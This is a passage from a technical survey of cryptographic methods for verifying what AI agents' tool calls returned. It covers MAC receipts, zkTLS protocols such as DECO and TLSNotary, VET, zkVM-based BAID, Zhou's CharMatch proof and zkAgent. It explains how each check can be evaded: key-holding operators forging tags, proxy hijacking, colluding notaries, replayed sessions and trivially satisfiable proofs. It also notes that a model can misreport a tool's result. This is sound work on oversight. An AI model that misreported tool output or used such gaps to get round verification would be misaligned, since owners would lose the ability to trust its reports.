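All three leave the client managing a limit. Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro (2014), in *Efficiently Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data*, instead strengthen the definition so that the adversary learns every verdict. They present a scheme for arbitrary computations that meets this definition, and much faster schemes for narrower classes of functions that cover many common statistics. This solves the problem with verdicts, but not the case where the worker has the client's secret key and so knows far more.

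### Public verification

*Overview of Verifiable Computing Techniques Providing Private and Public Verification* (Buchmann, Demirel and colleagues, 2016) divides schemes by who can check an answer. With private verification, checking requires a secret, so only the client can do it. With public verification, the client can publish everything needed for the check without helping a dishonest worker cheat.

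Parno and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a clinic. A doctor designs an analysis that takes a lot of computation and runs the setup once. Lab assistants send patients' data to a cloud service, and the patients check the results themselves. Nobody has to share a secret with the patients, and knowing the checking key doesn't let the cloud service cheat.

Their construction uses attribute-based encryption. In the form they need, each encrypted message carries an input x, and a key made for a function F opens the message only if F(x) = 1. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a batch of messages includes one from Alice, the scheme runs as follows:

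1. Whoever runs the setup publishes two encryption keys and gives the worker two decryption keys, one for F and one for its opposite.
2. The client picks two random messages and encrypts both with the input x attached. The worker can open the first only if the answer is yes and the second only if the answer is no.
3. The client applies a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to each random message and publishes the two results.
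4. The worker opens the message it can open and returns it.
5. Anyone can apply the one-way function to the returned message and see which published value it matches.

If Alice did write, the worker can open the "yes" message. To claim that she did not, it would need the "no" message, which it cannot open with either of its keys. The worker could check a guess against the published value, but guessing a long random message is infeasible. The client sends two messages because, with only one, it could not tell whether a worker that returned nothing was unable to open the message or refusing to.

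Parno and colleagues state soundness for a worker that knows the public keys and the published values. Such a worker can run the check itself, so it learns nothing new from the client's verdict, and the problem with rejections disappears.

The 2012 scheme handled only one bit of output at a time. With the efficient encryption schemes then available, it covered only Boolean formulas. Its security proof assumed that a cheater would choose an input before seeing the keys.

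A more basic limit is that public verification does not remove every secret from the scheme:

| Item | Private verification | Scheme by Parno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Key for computing | Worker has it | Worker has it |
| Key for encoding inputs | Client only | Public |
| Value for checking an answer | Client only | Public |
| Secrets from the setup | Client | Whoever ran the setup |
| Random messages behind the check | None in the general definition | Whoever encoded the input |

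Whoever encodes the input knows both random messages and could give the worker the wrong one. Parno and colleagues therefore say that a verifier has to trust both the encoder and the party that ran the setup. They suggest that a zero-knowledge proof that the check value is correct would remove the need to trust the encoder, but they are unsure how practical this would be. Some succinct proofs also have a setup secret that would let its holder prove false statements. If an operator did the setup, encoded the input and ran the computation, public verifiability would give an owner little protection.

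This kind of public verification differs from a digital signature, although Parno and colleagues call the worker's proof a "signature on computation". The worker in their scheme has no key with which it could sign a false record. Its proof passes the check because it was able to decrypt the right message, which it could do only because F(x) has the value it claims.

### When the prover has the secret

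Under the soundness theorems for secret-key schemes, a worker who receives the evaluation key and the encoded input, but not the client's secrets, has only a negligible probability of getting a false answer accepted. The theorems give no guarantee if the worker also has those secrets.

The absence of a guarantee does not prove that cheating is possible, but for privately verified schemes, Buchmann and colleagues note that a server that learned the verification key could pass off a wrong result as correct. The MAC example is even clearer, since the key holder gets from 56 to 90 with one multiplication and one addition. An operator with the key may still be honest and give only right answers, but the owner has to rely on that honesty. Hiding the key from the operator helps little if the operator can still have any record it likes tagged, as with a signature card that signs whatever its user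 submits.

A defender of runtime receipts can fairly reply that they were never meant to be verifiable computation. Basu's intended adversary is the model, which does not have the key. The runtime is therefore the challenger in the MAC game, and the theorem applies. Basu also claims less than soundness, since a receipt doesn't have to show that the tool computed correctly.

The literature on verifiable computation therefore does not refute Basu's scheme. It becomes relevant when someone offers the same receipts to an owner as evidence about the operator, who does hold the key.

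Giving the key only to the owner would not fix this, because the runtime could no longer issue receipts and the owner would have to see the mail server's reply before tagging it. Applebaum and colleagues avoid that difficulty because a computation on an input the client already has produces their tag. In a mailbox search, the answer depends on data on the mail server, which the owner has neither encoded nor tagged. The key would have to belong to a party that sees the genuine reply and is independent of the operator. The mail server's encrypted connection authenticates the reply, but often with a key that the runtime also holds.

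## Encrypted web sessions, where the prover does hold the MAC key

Agents reach most remote tools over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind https web addresses. When a runtime searches a mailbox, it is the TLS client, and the mail server's reply arrives with valid MAC tags. A saved copy of the reply and its tags would not prove to the owner what the server sent, because the operator also holds the MAC key and could have computed the tags itself.

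### Why a client can forge its own transcript

A TLS session begins with a handshake, in which the server identifies itself with a certificate and a digital signature, and the two sides agree on fresh secret keys. They then exchange data in chunks called records, which they encrypt and authenticate with those keys. The server signs part of the handshake but never the data. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that the client can therefore forge any session data with valid authentication tags.

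This doesn't endanger the client. Only two parties know the keys, so if the client receives a correctly tagged record that it did not write, the server must have written it. An outsider can't rule out that the client wrote the record, so the three messages from Alice give the runtime good evidence but give the owner none. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), an article from TLSNotary, an open-source project of the Ethereum Foundation, compares such a transcript to a screenshot of a bank balance.

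A zero-knowledge proof alone cannot show that a web session took place, because the client holds the session keys and could have encrypted anything. Zhang and colleagues describe a flawed protocol in which the client records the encrypted session and later proves that the records decrypt correctly, carry valid tags and support its claim. The client could prove all of this about records it made up. To prevent this, another party has to take part while the session is running.

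### How DECO withholds the key

In DECO, the prover and the verifier jointly act as the TLS client, and the server runs unmodified TLS. For an agent, the prover would be the operator's runtime and the verifier would be the owner or someone the owner trusts.

The first phase is a three-party handshake. Let G be a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, and let s·G mean G added to itself s times, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

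1. The server picks a secret s_S and sends its certificate with a signed value Y_S = s_S·G. The prover and the verifier both check the signature.
2. The verifier picks a secret s_V and gives the prover s_V·G.
3. The prover picks a secret s_P and sends the server the sum s_P·G + s_V·G, which looks like an ordinary client's value.
4. The server multiplies that sum by s_S to get the session secret Z. The prover can compute s_P·Y_S and the verifier can compute s_V·Y_S. These add up to Z, but neither party knows Z.
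5. The prover and the verifier derive the session keys by two-party computation, which lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The prover gets the encryption key and one share of the MAC key. The verifier gets the other share.

The server's MAC key is the sum of the two shares. (This is the version for an older type of TLS encryption with separate keys for encryption and authentication. The most common type today, AES-GCM, uses one key for both, and DECO splits that key instead.)

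The rest of the session runs as follows:

1. The prover writes the request, and the two parties jointly compute its tag. The verifier does not see the request.
2. The server replies. The prover can decrypt the reply but can't yet check its tag.
3. The prover commits by sending the verifier the encrypted request and reply, along with its own key share.
4. The verifier reveals its share. The prover can now check the reply's tag.
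5. The prover proves a statement about the decrypted reply.

After the fourth step the prover has the whole MAC key and could forge tags, but the verifier already has the records. The one-time MAC with the key a = 17 and b = 5 shows why the order matters. Suppose the prover's random shares of a and b are 60 and 40, and the verifier's are 58 and 66. The sums, 118 and 106, leave remainders of 17 and 5 when divided by 101. The mail server tags "3" with 56. To commit to "5" instead, the prover needs the tag 90, but it can't learn anything about the key from its own shares, so a guess succeeds 1 time in 101. Once it has the verifier's shares it can compute 90, but it has already committed to "3".

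Tagging the request jointly could be slow, because a two-party computation takes far more work than an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this work by using HMAC's two nested hashes. The parties jointly process only the block that contains the key, and the prover then hashes the request on its own. The parties finish with a short joint computation for the outer hash, so the amount of joint work doesn't depend on the request's length.

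For the final proof, DECO lets the prover reveal selected parts of the reply, or prove a fact such as "the count is above two" without revealing the count. If the prover revealed the encryption key, the verifier would see everything, including any password in the request. A genuine fragment can still mislead out of context. For example, an email in the mailbox might contain the words "five messages from Alice", and a dishonest prover could present them as the server's count. DECO therefore also requires the prover to show that the fragment comes from the right field of the reply.

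If the verifier accepts, the prover sent a request of the agreed form to that server, and the server's reply supports the statement. This establishes that the call happened and what its input and output were.

In the most demanding test by Zhang and colleagues, a prover used a stock price from a website to settle a financial bet without revealing the bet's terms. This took 13.77 seconds with both parties in the same region and 18.64 seconds between Ohio and Oregon, excluding preparation the parties can do in advance. Generating the zero-knowledge proof took 12.97 seconds in both cases, so revealing the relevant text would be much faster.

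### Notaries and proxies

Evidence of this kind is called a web proof, and the techniques for making it are called zkTLS. According to TLSNotary, every zkTLS protocol so far convinces only the verifier that took part in the session. Nobody else can rule out that the prover and the verifier invented the session together.

An owner who runs the verifier therefore doesn't have to trust any third party except the server, but the owner's software must be online for every call the agent makes. An auditor who arrives a month later cannot run the verifier for those calls. In such cases a notary takes the verifier's place and signs a statement about the session. Anyone can check the signature with the notary's public key, but a person who relies on the statement has to trust the notary.

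TLSNotary's default design resembles DECO. TLSNotary's notary never sees the decrypted data or learns which server the prover contacted. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the notary can see the session's time, message lengths, the number of round trips and the type of encryption. The software supports TLS 1.2 but not yet TLS 1.3.

Proxy designs use a simpler idea. The verifier sits between the prover and the server, forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. The prover knows the keys but can't replace a record that the verifier received directly from the server.

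The prover might still be able to reinterpret that record. With the usual TLS encryption methods, someone who knows the key can prepare a ciphertext that decrypts to one message under the real key and to a different message under another. *Proxying Is Enough* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client with some influence over the server's data could use this to pass off a bank balance of 10 as 1,000. The obvious defence is a zero-knowledge proof that the key came from the handshake, but such proofs can require a lot of computation.

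Luo and colleagues prove that ordinary web traffic doesn't need one. A web server's reply normally starts with a header containing a status code and the date, and only a few hundred thousand versions of it are plausible within any given hour. A false decryption would also have to begin with a plausible header. By their bound, an attacker who made a trillion trillion attempts would have less than a one in a trillion chance of success. The prover can then reveal the key that protects the server's messages. Its password stays secret, because TLS uses a different key in each direction.

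They estimate that dropping the extra cryptography cuts running time by 60% to 90%. The estimate relies on figures from other groups' papers because most of the competing code was not public. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a proxy design that keeps the proof about the key. This design finishes in one to two seconds on typical connections, so leaving out the proof would now save about a second at most.

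TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the project's two designs for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply:

| | Joint computation | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Who connects to the server | Prover | Verifier |
| What prevents forgery | Prover lacks part of the key until it commits | Verifier has the original encrypted records |
| Extra assumption | None | Nobody diverts the verifier's connection to a fake server |
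| Verifier learns which server | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Time on cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Time on mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Time on fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Most of the difference comes from the 30 MB or so that the prover uploads before the handshake in the joint design. This upload alone takes 52 seconds at 5 Mbps. Hosted agents usually run in data centres with fast connections, and at 1 Gbps the proxy is only 1.8 times as fast as the joint design.

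The proxy's extra assumption is a weakness if the operator is the adversary. Luo and colleagues note that a client that takes over the connection between the verifier and the server at the right moment can defeat their scheme, even if the verifier knows the server's certificate in advance. An operator that also supplied the verifier's network would be well placed to do this. TLSNotary recommends the joint design when the stakes are high.

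### VET: proofs for a whole agent

An agent makes many calls, including calls to the model itself. VET, a framework by Grigor and colleagues, combines evidence about each of them. Grigor and colleagues treat a dishonest operator as the adversary and assume that the model's provider and the tool servers behave correctly and don't collude with the operator. The main thing left to check is the code that connects the model to the tools, which runs on the operator's machine.

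Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the method for verifying each one. For a web tool, the document gives the server's name, the notary's public key, and hashes of the programs that turn the agent's text into web requests and read the replies. If an operator changed a search for Alice into a search for Alicia, the request would not match the one the listed program produces from the agent's text.

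Grigor and colleagues prove a composition theorem. If each component's proof system accepts honest runs and resists a certain class of adversaries, the combined system accepts honest runs and resists any adversary that belongs to all of those classes. The verifier has to check every individual proof and check that the steps fit together. If it accepts a false history whose steps fit together, at least one of the individual proofs must be a forgery. The chance of this grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If each proof had a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of being forged, a run of 1,000 steps would have less than a one in a billion chance of containing a forgery.

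The theorem also means that one weak component limits the guarantee for the agent's full history. For example, if one tool's proof depends on an honest notary, so does that guarantee.

In the mailbox case, one web proof would show that the mail server returned three messages. Another would show what the runtime sent to the model and what came back. If the operator changed three to five between those steps, the transcripts would not match and the verifier would reject them. If the model itself wrote "five" after reading three messages, every proof would pass. The owner would still have to compare the report with the tool's output, but would know that the error came from the model, not the operator.

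The main measurements cover calls to language models, not to tools. Grigor and colleagues used TLSNotary's joint design with 500-byte requests and 1 KB replies, on cloud machines with four virtual processors. For comparison, the results also include their "TEE proxy", a proxy inside trusted hardware. Times are in seconds, and the figures in brackets are multiples of the time a direct call takes.

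| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 (1.5×) | 7.30 (3.4×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 (1.4×) | 6.61 (3.7×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 (1.2×) | 8.86 (1.9×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 (1.8×) | 5.94 (7.9×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 (1.8×) | 6.03 (6.7×) |

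Grigor and colleagues summarise the overhead as typically less than three times a direct call. That is true for all five models at the first message, but for only one by the 32nd. The cost grows because each request to a model repeats the whole conversation, so the transcript keeps getting longer. However, the multiples for the 32nd message use a short direct call as the baseline, and a direct call with a long conversation might also be slower. The first-message times seem to leave out the initial setup of about 1.5 seconds, since the paper elsewhere gives 2.93 seconds for a single notarised call to Mistral 8B, or about 3.3 times a direct call.

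These figures are for an improved version that prepares the next channel while the current request is running. A simpler version opened one large channel for the whole conversation, took 9.8 seconds to set up and ran out of capacity after six messages. Even with the improved version, the notaries that Grigor and colleagues ran allowed at most 64 KB in each direction per session, and the public notary allowed 4 KB up and 16 KB down. A tool that returned a few long emails could exceed those limits. To keep the conversation itself small enough, Grigor and colleagues suggest periodically summarising older messages, as many agents already do.

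The case study is VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision, and attaches a proof to each trade. The market data is public, so the trusted-hardware proxy handles it. The calls to Claude contain a secret access key and may contain private instructions, so VeriTrade uses web proofs for them. A decision took 5.80 seconds on average over 20 runs, compared with 4.20 seconds when the hardware proxy also handled the model calls. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally.

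Anyone who trusts the notary, the hardware and the outside services can check that a trade came from the declared agent. But the operator can still withhold decisions it dislikes. VET also has no protection against replay, so a search from last week would pass as today's unless the revealed transcript contained a date and the owner checked it. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic timestamps or public random values.

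### Collusion, false data and tools without TLS

A notary that colludes with the prover can put a valid signature on a statement about a session that never happened. The operator must therefore not control the notary, because it would then be like a runtime that signs its own receipts. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) describes a related problem at Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency. Peer alone held the signing key for its proxy system, so one compromised operator could have approved a payment that never took place. Peer has since moved the key into trusted hardware.

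One defence is to require statements from several independent notaries. This works for a mailbox search, which an agent can safely repeat, but much less well for a payment, because each notary has to witness its own session and every session would send the payment again. Grigor and colleagues propose splitting a single notary among several organisations, which would avoid the repetition, but TLSNotary considers such a notary not yet practical. *Collusion-Minimized TLS Attestation Protocol for Decentralized Applications* (Şen, Osmanoğlu and colleagues, 2026) is part of the continuing work on the problem.

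DECO, VET and the proxy scheme all assume an honest server, so none of them protects against false data from it. A web proof shows only where the data came from, and it is valid even if the data is wrong or the operator owns the server. For example, a search tool at the operator's own web address can have a valid certificate, and an honest notary would confirm that the server sent whatever the operator chose to return. Web proofs are therefore most useful when the server belongs to someone with no stake in the answer, which is usually true of a large email provider. The owner also needs to see enough of the transcript to know whose mailbox the agent searched.

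Some tools never open a TLS connection. Shell commands, file edits and queries to a local database run inside the deployment boundary, so no outside server sends a reply that a notary could witness. Grigor and colleagues recommend trusted hardware or succinct proofs for these tools.

Web proofs can also be a poor fit for tools that use TLS. Some agents reach their tools through a routing service, so the agent's TLS session ends at the router. A web proof of that session shows what the router returned, which may differ from what the tool returned. *TrustedARI* (2026), a design for such routers, argues that existing notary systems would have to prove almost the entire request and reply in this setting, with prohibitive overhead, and that proxy systems lack the usage-based billing that routers need.

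## What a succinct proof shows about a tool call

When a tool runs entirely on the operator's machine, no outside server or notary sees the call. The operator can still prove to the owner, without a secret key, that the tool computed its answer correctly. But a proof covers only one precisely stated claim, and in several published designs that claim is narrower than "the agent searched the mailbox and found three messages".

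### Statement and witness

Every succinct proof concerns a relation R, a test that takes two inputs and returns 1 or 0. The prover and verifier both know the public input x, but only the prover knows the private witness w. The prover claims to know a w for which R(x, w) = 1.

Suppose the messages are in an archive file on the operator's disk, and the owner kept a hash h of that file before handing it over. A proof about Alice's messages could then use:

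- as the public input x, the hash h, the name "Alice" and the count 3
- as the private witness w, the archive itself
- as the relation R, a test that the archive hashes to h and contains exactly three messages from Alice.

A setup algorithm generates public parameters. The prover combines them with x and w to make a proof π, and the verifier checks π against x without seeing w. The proof is succinct if it is short and quick to check, however long the test itself takes. Such a proof is usually called a SNARK, short for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends only a single message.

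*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), a study of compiler errors in proof systems, defines soundness in the usual way. Soundness in this sense protects the verifier only against false statements, which is not quite enough for the archive. There are far more possible archives than 256-bit hashes, so some archive with the hash h almost certainly contains five messages from Alice, even though nobody could ever find it. The statement "such an archive exists" is then true for five messages as well as for three, so soundness alone doesn't stop anyone from proving it for five.

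Knowledge soundness closes this gap by requiring that a successful prover really has a witness. For every efficient prover there must be an efficient algorithm, called an extractor, that can obtain a witness w from the prover's program, so that

Pr[ Verify accepts π for x, and R(x, w) = 0 ] ≤ negl(λ).

An operator that could prove "five" would therefore have a second archive with the same hash, which is infeasible to find.

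A proof is also zero-knowledge if the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more. Cryptographers define this with a simulator, an algorithm that makes convincing proofs without knowing the witness. If nobody can tell simulated proofs from real ones, the real ones can't reveal anything about the witness. The simulator needs some advantage over ordinary provers, since otherwise anyone could use it to forge proofs. In some systems that advantage is a secret from the setup.

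### A prover without a secret key

A proof system turns the relation into equations, and a false claim leaves those equations without a solution. A small example modulo 101 shows how. Give each sender a number, with Alice as 7, and let the archive hold five messages, from senders 7, 12, 7, 30 and 7. For each message, let d be the sender's number minus 7. The prover has to supply two numbers, v and b, that satisfy

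b = 1 − d·v and b·d = 0 (mod 101).

When a message is from Alice, d is 0, so the left-hand equation forces b to be 1. For any other sender, the right-hand equation forces b to be 0, and the prover has to find a v that makes d·v equal to 1. The sum of the b values is the number of messages from Alice.

| Sender | d | v | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 81 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
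| 30 | 23 | 22 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 3. To prove a total of 5, the prover would need b = 1 for sender 12, but then b·d would be 5 instead of 0. The prover can't do this even though it knows every number in the table, whereas anyone with the one-time MAC key could compute the tag for "5". A real system uses a much larger prime, adds equations for the hash, and lets the verifier check everything at once without seeing the values.

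*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that an agent's use of a key proves that someone holds the key, but not which code that party ran. The kinds of evidence compare as follows.

| | MAC receipt | 2009 scheme by Gennaro and colleagues | Succinct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to make the evidence | Secret key | Evaluation key and encoded input | Program, inputs and public parameters |
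| Needed to check it | The same secret key | Client's secret key | Public verification key |
| What would let a cheat forge it | The MAC key | Client's secret key | Setup secrets, if the system has any |

The middle row matters as well as the last to an owner who doubts the operator. The operator can hold everything it needs to make and check proofs without putting the owner at a disadvantage.

### Running a local tool in a zkVM

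Writing equations by hand for every tool would be slow and error-prone. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, runs an ordinary program and outputs a proof of the run. Developers often write these programs in Rust, a general-purpose language. Lin and colleagues describe a zkVM as five algorithms:

1. Setup generates the public parameters and a verification key. The parameters include a limit on the number of steps a program may take.
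2. CommitProg computes a short fingerprint of the program, called a commitment.
3. Compile turns the program's instructions into templates for equations.
4. Prove runs the program on its public and private inputs, records the state of the machine after every step, and proves that each state follows from the one before.
5. Verify takes the verification key, the program's commitment, the public input, the output and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

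None of these steps gives the prover an authentication key. Its private input is data, such as the archive.

If the owner accepts a proof that the search program returned 3 for "Alice" on the archive with hash h, the operator has that archive and the program does return 3. This establishes the input and the output, provided that the owner knows what the program does and got h from somewhere other than the operator, since an operator that could choose h could also choose the archive.

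The proof is weaker evidence that the agent made the call. The agent might guess "three", and the operator might run the search an hour later to produce a proof. This hardly matters for a pure calculation, since the answer is right either way, but it matters much more for a tool that changes something. A proof about a file-deletion program shows what the program computed, but doesn't show that the file was deleted from the disk.

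Grigor and colleagues consider succinct proofs suitable for local tools and small models, but too computationally demanding for large models. Even for a local tool, the program has to be deterministic. The virtual machine has no clock or network connection, so the prover has to supply any date, random number or web page as an input.

### Searching a live mailbox

That limitation matters when the messages are on a mail server, because the owner has no hash of them in advance. Suppose the operator proves that "the reply lists five messages from Alice", with the server's reply as the private witness. The operator could instead invent a reply listing five messages from Alice, run the search program on it and obtain a valid proof without an internet connection. The statement would be true of the invented reply, but the proof would not show whether the runtime contacted the mail server.

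Adding more computation to the proof cannot fix this, because the missing fact is about the outside world. The relation has to include evidence that the operator could not have made alone. For example, if the search program also checks a notary's signature on the reply, the proof shows that the count is correct for data the notary signed.

BAID, Lin and colleagues' identity system for agents, combines the two kinds of evidence. An agent's identity is the commitment to its program, so an operator that swaps the program can't produce proofs that match the identity. The zkVM makes one proof for each turn of a conversation. When the model runs on someone else's servers, zkTLS authenticates its replies, so BAID doesn't have to prove the model's computation. A mail server's reply would also need to be authenticated, because the zkVM would otherwise accept whatever the operator supplied.

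Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, identifies another gap in BAID. An agent can acquire a new tool while running without any change to its program or to the commitment to that program, so a valid BAID proof doesn't show which tools the agent could use. Zhou also describes BAID as a proof of a model's full computation that takes about 120 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. That description doesn't fit BAID's design, which gets model replies through zkTLS, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a BAID proof takes.

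### A valid proof of very little

Zhou's own proof is a harder case, because it sounds much closer to what an owner wants. Zhou aims to verify that an agent used the model it declared. A replay service runs that model again on the recorded input, and a score called CharMatch compares the new output with the original:

CharMatch = (number of positions with the same character) ÷ (length of the longer text).

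The agent passes if the score is at least a threshold θ. To keep the texts private, the prover makes a succinct proof that the score reaches θ. This takes little computation. For texts of 1,024 characters, the relation takes 19,238 equations, compared with Zhou's estimate of about 10 billion for a language model's computation. On an Apple M2 computer, proving took 174 milliseconds for 1,024 characters and 750 milliseconds for 4,096. Verification took 1.3 milliseconds.

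According to Zhou, the proof shows that the prover has two strings whose score exceeds θ. It does not show that the declared model produced either string. Believing that requires trusting the replay service, and the proof adds privacy.

In the published formula, the verifier checks the proof using the threshold and its own secret key, but has no hash of either string. Any text matches itself perfectly, so a prover could satisfy the relation with two copies of the same sentence, without running a model. The proof would be valid, and knowledge soundness would still hold. Zhou's framework separately logs a signed hash of each output, but the formula does not connect the proof to that log.

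Even when both texts are genuine, they can score high despite differing in the detail that matters most. "You have 3 messages from Alice" and "You have 5 messages from Alice" differ in one character out of 30, which gives a score of 0.967. Zhou uses a threshold of 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose, because models rarely repeat their prose exactly. In tests of nine models, the average score between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The average score between models from different providers was 0.114, slightly above the threshold for prose, so an average answer from the wrong model would pass. Zhou incorrectly describes this average as well below the threshold.

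Unlike most SNARKs, this proof also relies on a secret key held by the verifier, so only the chosen auditor can check it, and the auditor can't use it to convince anyone else. Zhou intends this, partly to stop an agent from shopping around for a lenient auditor, but an owner who isn't the chosen auditor gets no evidence from the proof.

### One proof for a whole transcript

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) covers far more of an agent's run. The adversary is a provider that hosts the model and some of the tools, and might run a cheaper model than the one it advertises or invent a tool's result to steer the agent's next step. zkAgent proves the model's entire computation, from converting the text into numbers to choosing each word. It also ties every tool result to a further proof, using zkTLS if the result came from a website and a zkVM if a program computed it.

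A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The obvious method makes a separate proof for every token, which repeats much of the work. zkAgent instead waits until the transcript is finished. In the usual design for language models, the calculation at each position depends only on the tokens before it, so one pass over the whole transcript reproduces the model's prediction at every position. The procedure is then roughly this:

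1. The agent finishes its run, and the prover collects the full transcript of the user's request, the model's text and the tool results.
2. The prover runs the model once over the transcript and proves that it did so correctly.
3. Wherever the model wrote a token, the proof shows that the model would have chosen that token at that point.
4. Wherever a tool result appears, a zkTLS or zkVM proof shows where it came from.

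Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the model has to use rounded values. Wang and colleagues choose the rounding from the model's weights alone, which ensures that an honest proof never fails because of an unusual input.

Proving a 512-token transcript from GPT-2 took 0.40 seconds per token, about three and a half minutes in total, and verification took 0.42 seconds. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even its largest version has only 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report a 767-fold gain in proving speed over *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a system designed to prove the computation of a model that uses no tools. In the same comparison, verification with zkGPT took 4,361 seconds, more than an hour.

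Wang and colleagues also tested zkAgent on a real run of a coding assistant, which took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to verify. The abstract doesn't give the model or the transcript length. At the speed of the GPT-2 test, 99.74 seconds would cover about 250 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words. Real coding sessions are usually much longer, so the result shows that the whole process works, but not that it would be practical for a typical session.

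As with VET, a provider could not change the mail server's three messages to five on the way to the model. The combined proof still relies on more than mathematics, because its zkTLS part depends on an honest notary or on a verifier that took part in the session.

A single proof for the whole transcript also makes some omissions harder. If the provider cut out a request to forward two messages, it would have to prove that the model would have written the rest without it, which would often be false. But the provider could run the task several times and present only the transcript it preferred. It could also forward the messages from outside the agent, where no transcript would record it.

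Only someone who has the model's weights can make such a proof, so an operator that rents a model from another company would need that company to make it.

### What proving costs

Several other systems prove the model's computation but not its tool calls. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also checks a finished sequence of tokens instead of repeating the work for each token. It reports proving speeds of 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer open model from Google, with verification in 1 to 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens a minute, a 1,000-token answer takes about 12 minutes to prove, and a 20,000-token transcript would take almost four hours. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

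Proving times for larger models vary widely. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, proves a 13-billion-parameter model's computation on 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes. Another system, zkPyTorch, needs 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. These figures come from different machines and do not all measure the same thing, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

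| System | Model | Reported proving time | Includes tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.40 s per token | Yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 0.34 s per token | No |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 0.70 s per token | No |
| zkLLM | 13B model | Under 15 min for one pass over 2,048 tokens | No |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 150 s per token | No |

Researchers are still working to reduce this overhead. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, assemble proofs for different models from a shared set of reusable parts, again for the model's computation only. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, seek a lighter alternative to a full proof. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem*, their method cuts proof generation from roughly 15 minutes per query to milliseconds.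 The paper comes from Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, so the foundation has an interest in the result. It also presents the method as a way to verify only the model's computation, not the rest of the agent.

### Basu's objections

Basu argues that zero-knowledge proofs are the wrong tool for interactive personal agents because they take too long, need expensive hardware, and prove only that the model ran correctly, not that its output is true.

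The complaint about time is largely right. Basu wants answers in under a second and describes zkAgent as taking minutes per query, which is close to the 99.74 seconds that Wang and colleagues report. But the proof doesn't have to arrive with the answer. Zhou, for example, treats proof generation as a background task that runs afterwards. An owner could immediately read that there are three messages from Alice and receive the proof ten minutes later. For a payment, the agent would have to wait for the proof, because a late one would reveal a problem only after the money had left.

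Basu's complaint also concerns proofs of the language model. A proof for a local search program covers only that program, which may be a far smaller computation than the model. An operator could prove the tool's output and leave the model out of the proof. The owner would not learn which model wrote the report, but could compare the report with a result that the operator could not have altered.

Basu points out that proving a model's computation typically requires specialised graphics processors, which a personal device doesn't have. An owner who runs an agent on a laptop would need that hardware to make proofs, but doesn't face a dishonest operator. With a hosted agent, the provider makes the proof on its own machines and the owner only verifies it. An owner with a modest device can therefore still use proofs, but may pay for them through the price of the service.

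Basu calls the gap between correct computation and true claims the most critical problem. If a model's computation is correct but its output is a hallucination, the proof is still valid. This is a fair criticism of zkLLM, zkGPT, DeepProve and OpenLLM. If the operator feeds the model an invented search result, these systems can still prove that the model processed it correctly.

But Basu treats zkAgent the same way, as a proof that a specific model produced a given output, which leaves out its tool results. zkAgent probably already covered these when Basu wrote. It first appeared in February 2026, a month before Basu's paper, and was last revised in May. An earlier summary by Wang and colleagues, under a different title, already lists tool interactions among the things the system proves, without explaining how. It is also unclear which text Basu meant, because Basu's reference list gives zkAgent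 a different subtitle, different co-authors and a different archive number.

Part of Basu's objection still applies to zkAgent. As with VET, the proof is still valid if the model itself writes "five" after reading three messages, so someone has to compare the report with the tool's output. NabaOS's verification program does this, but it doesn't depend on a MAC and could read a proved result just as well. Basu's comparison table lists receipts as catching hallucinations and proofs as not catching them, but it compares a MAC plus a checking program with a proof alone. Elsewhere, Basu accepts that the two methods could work together.

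Neither method makes a tool's data true.

### Setup secrets

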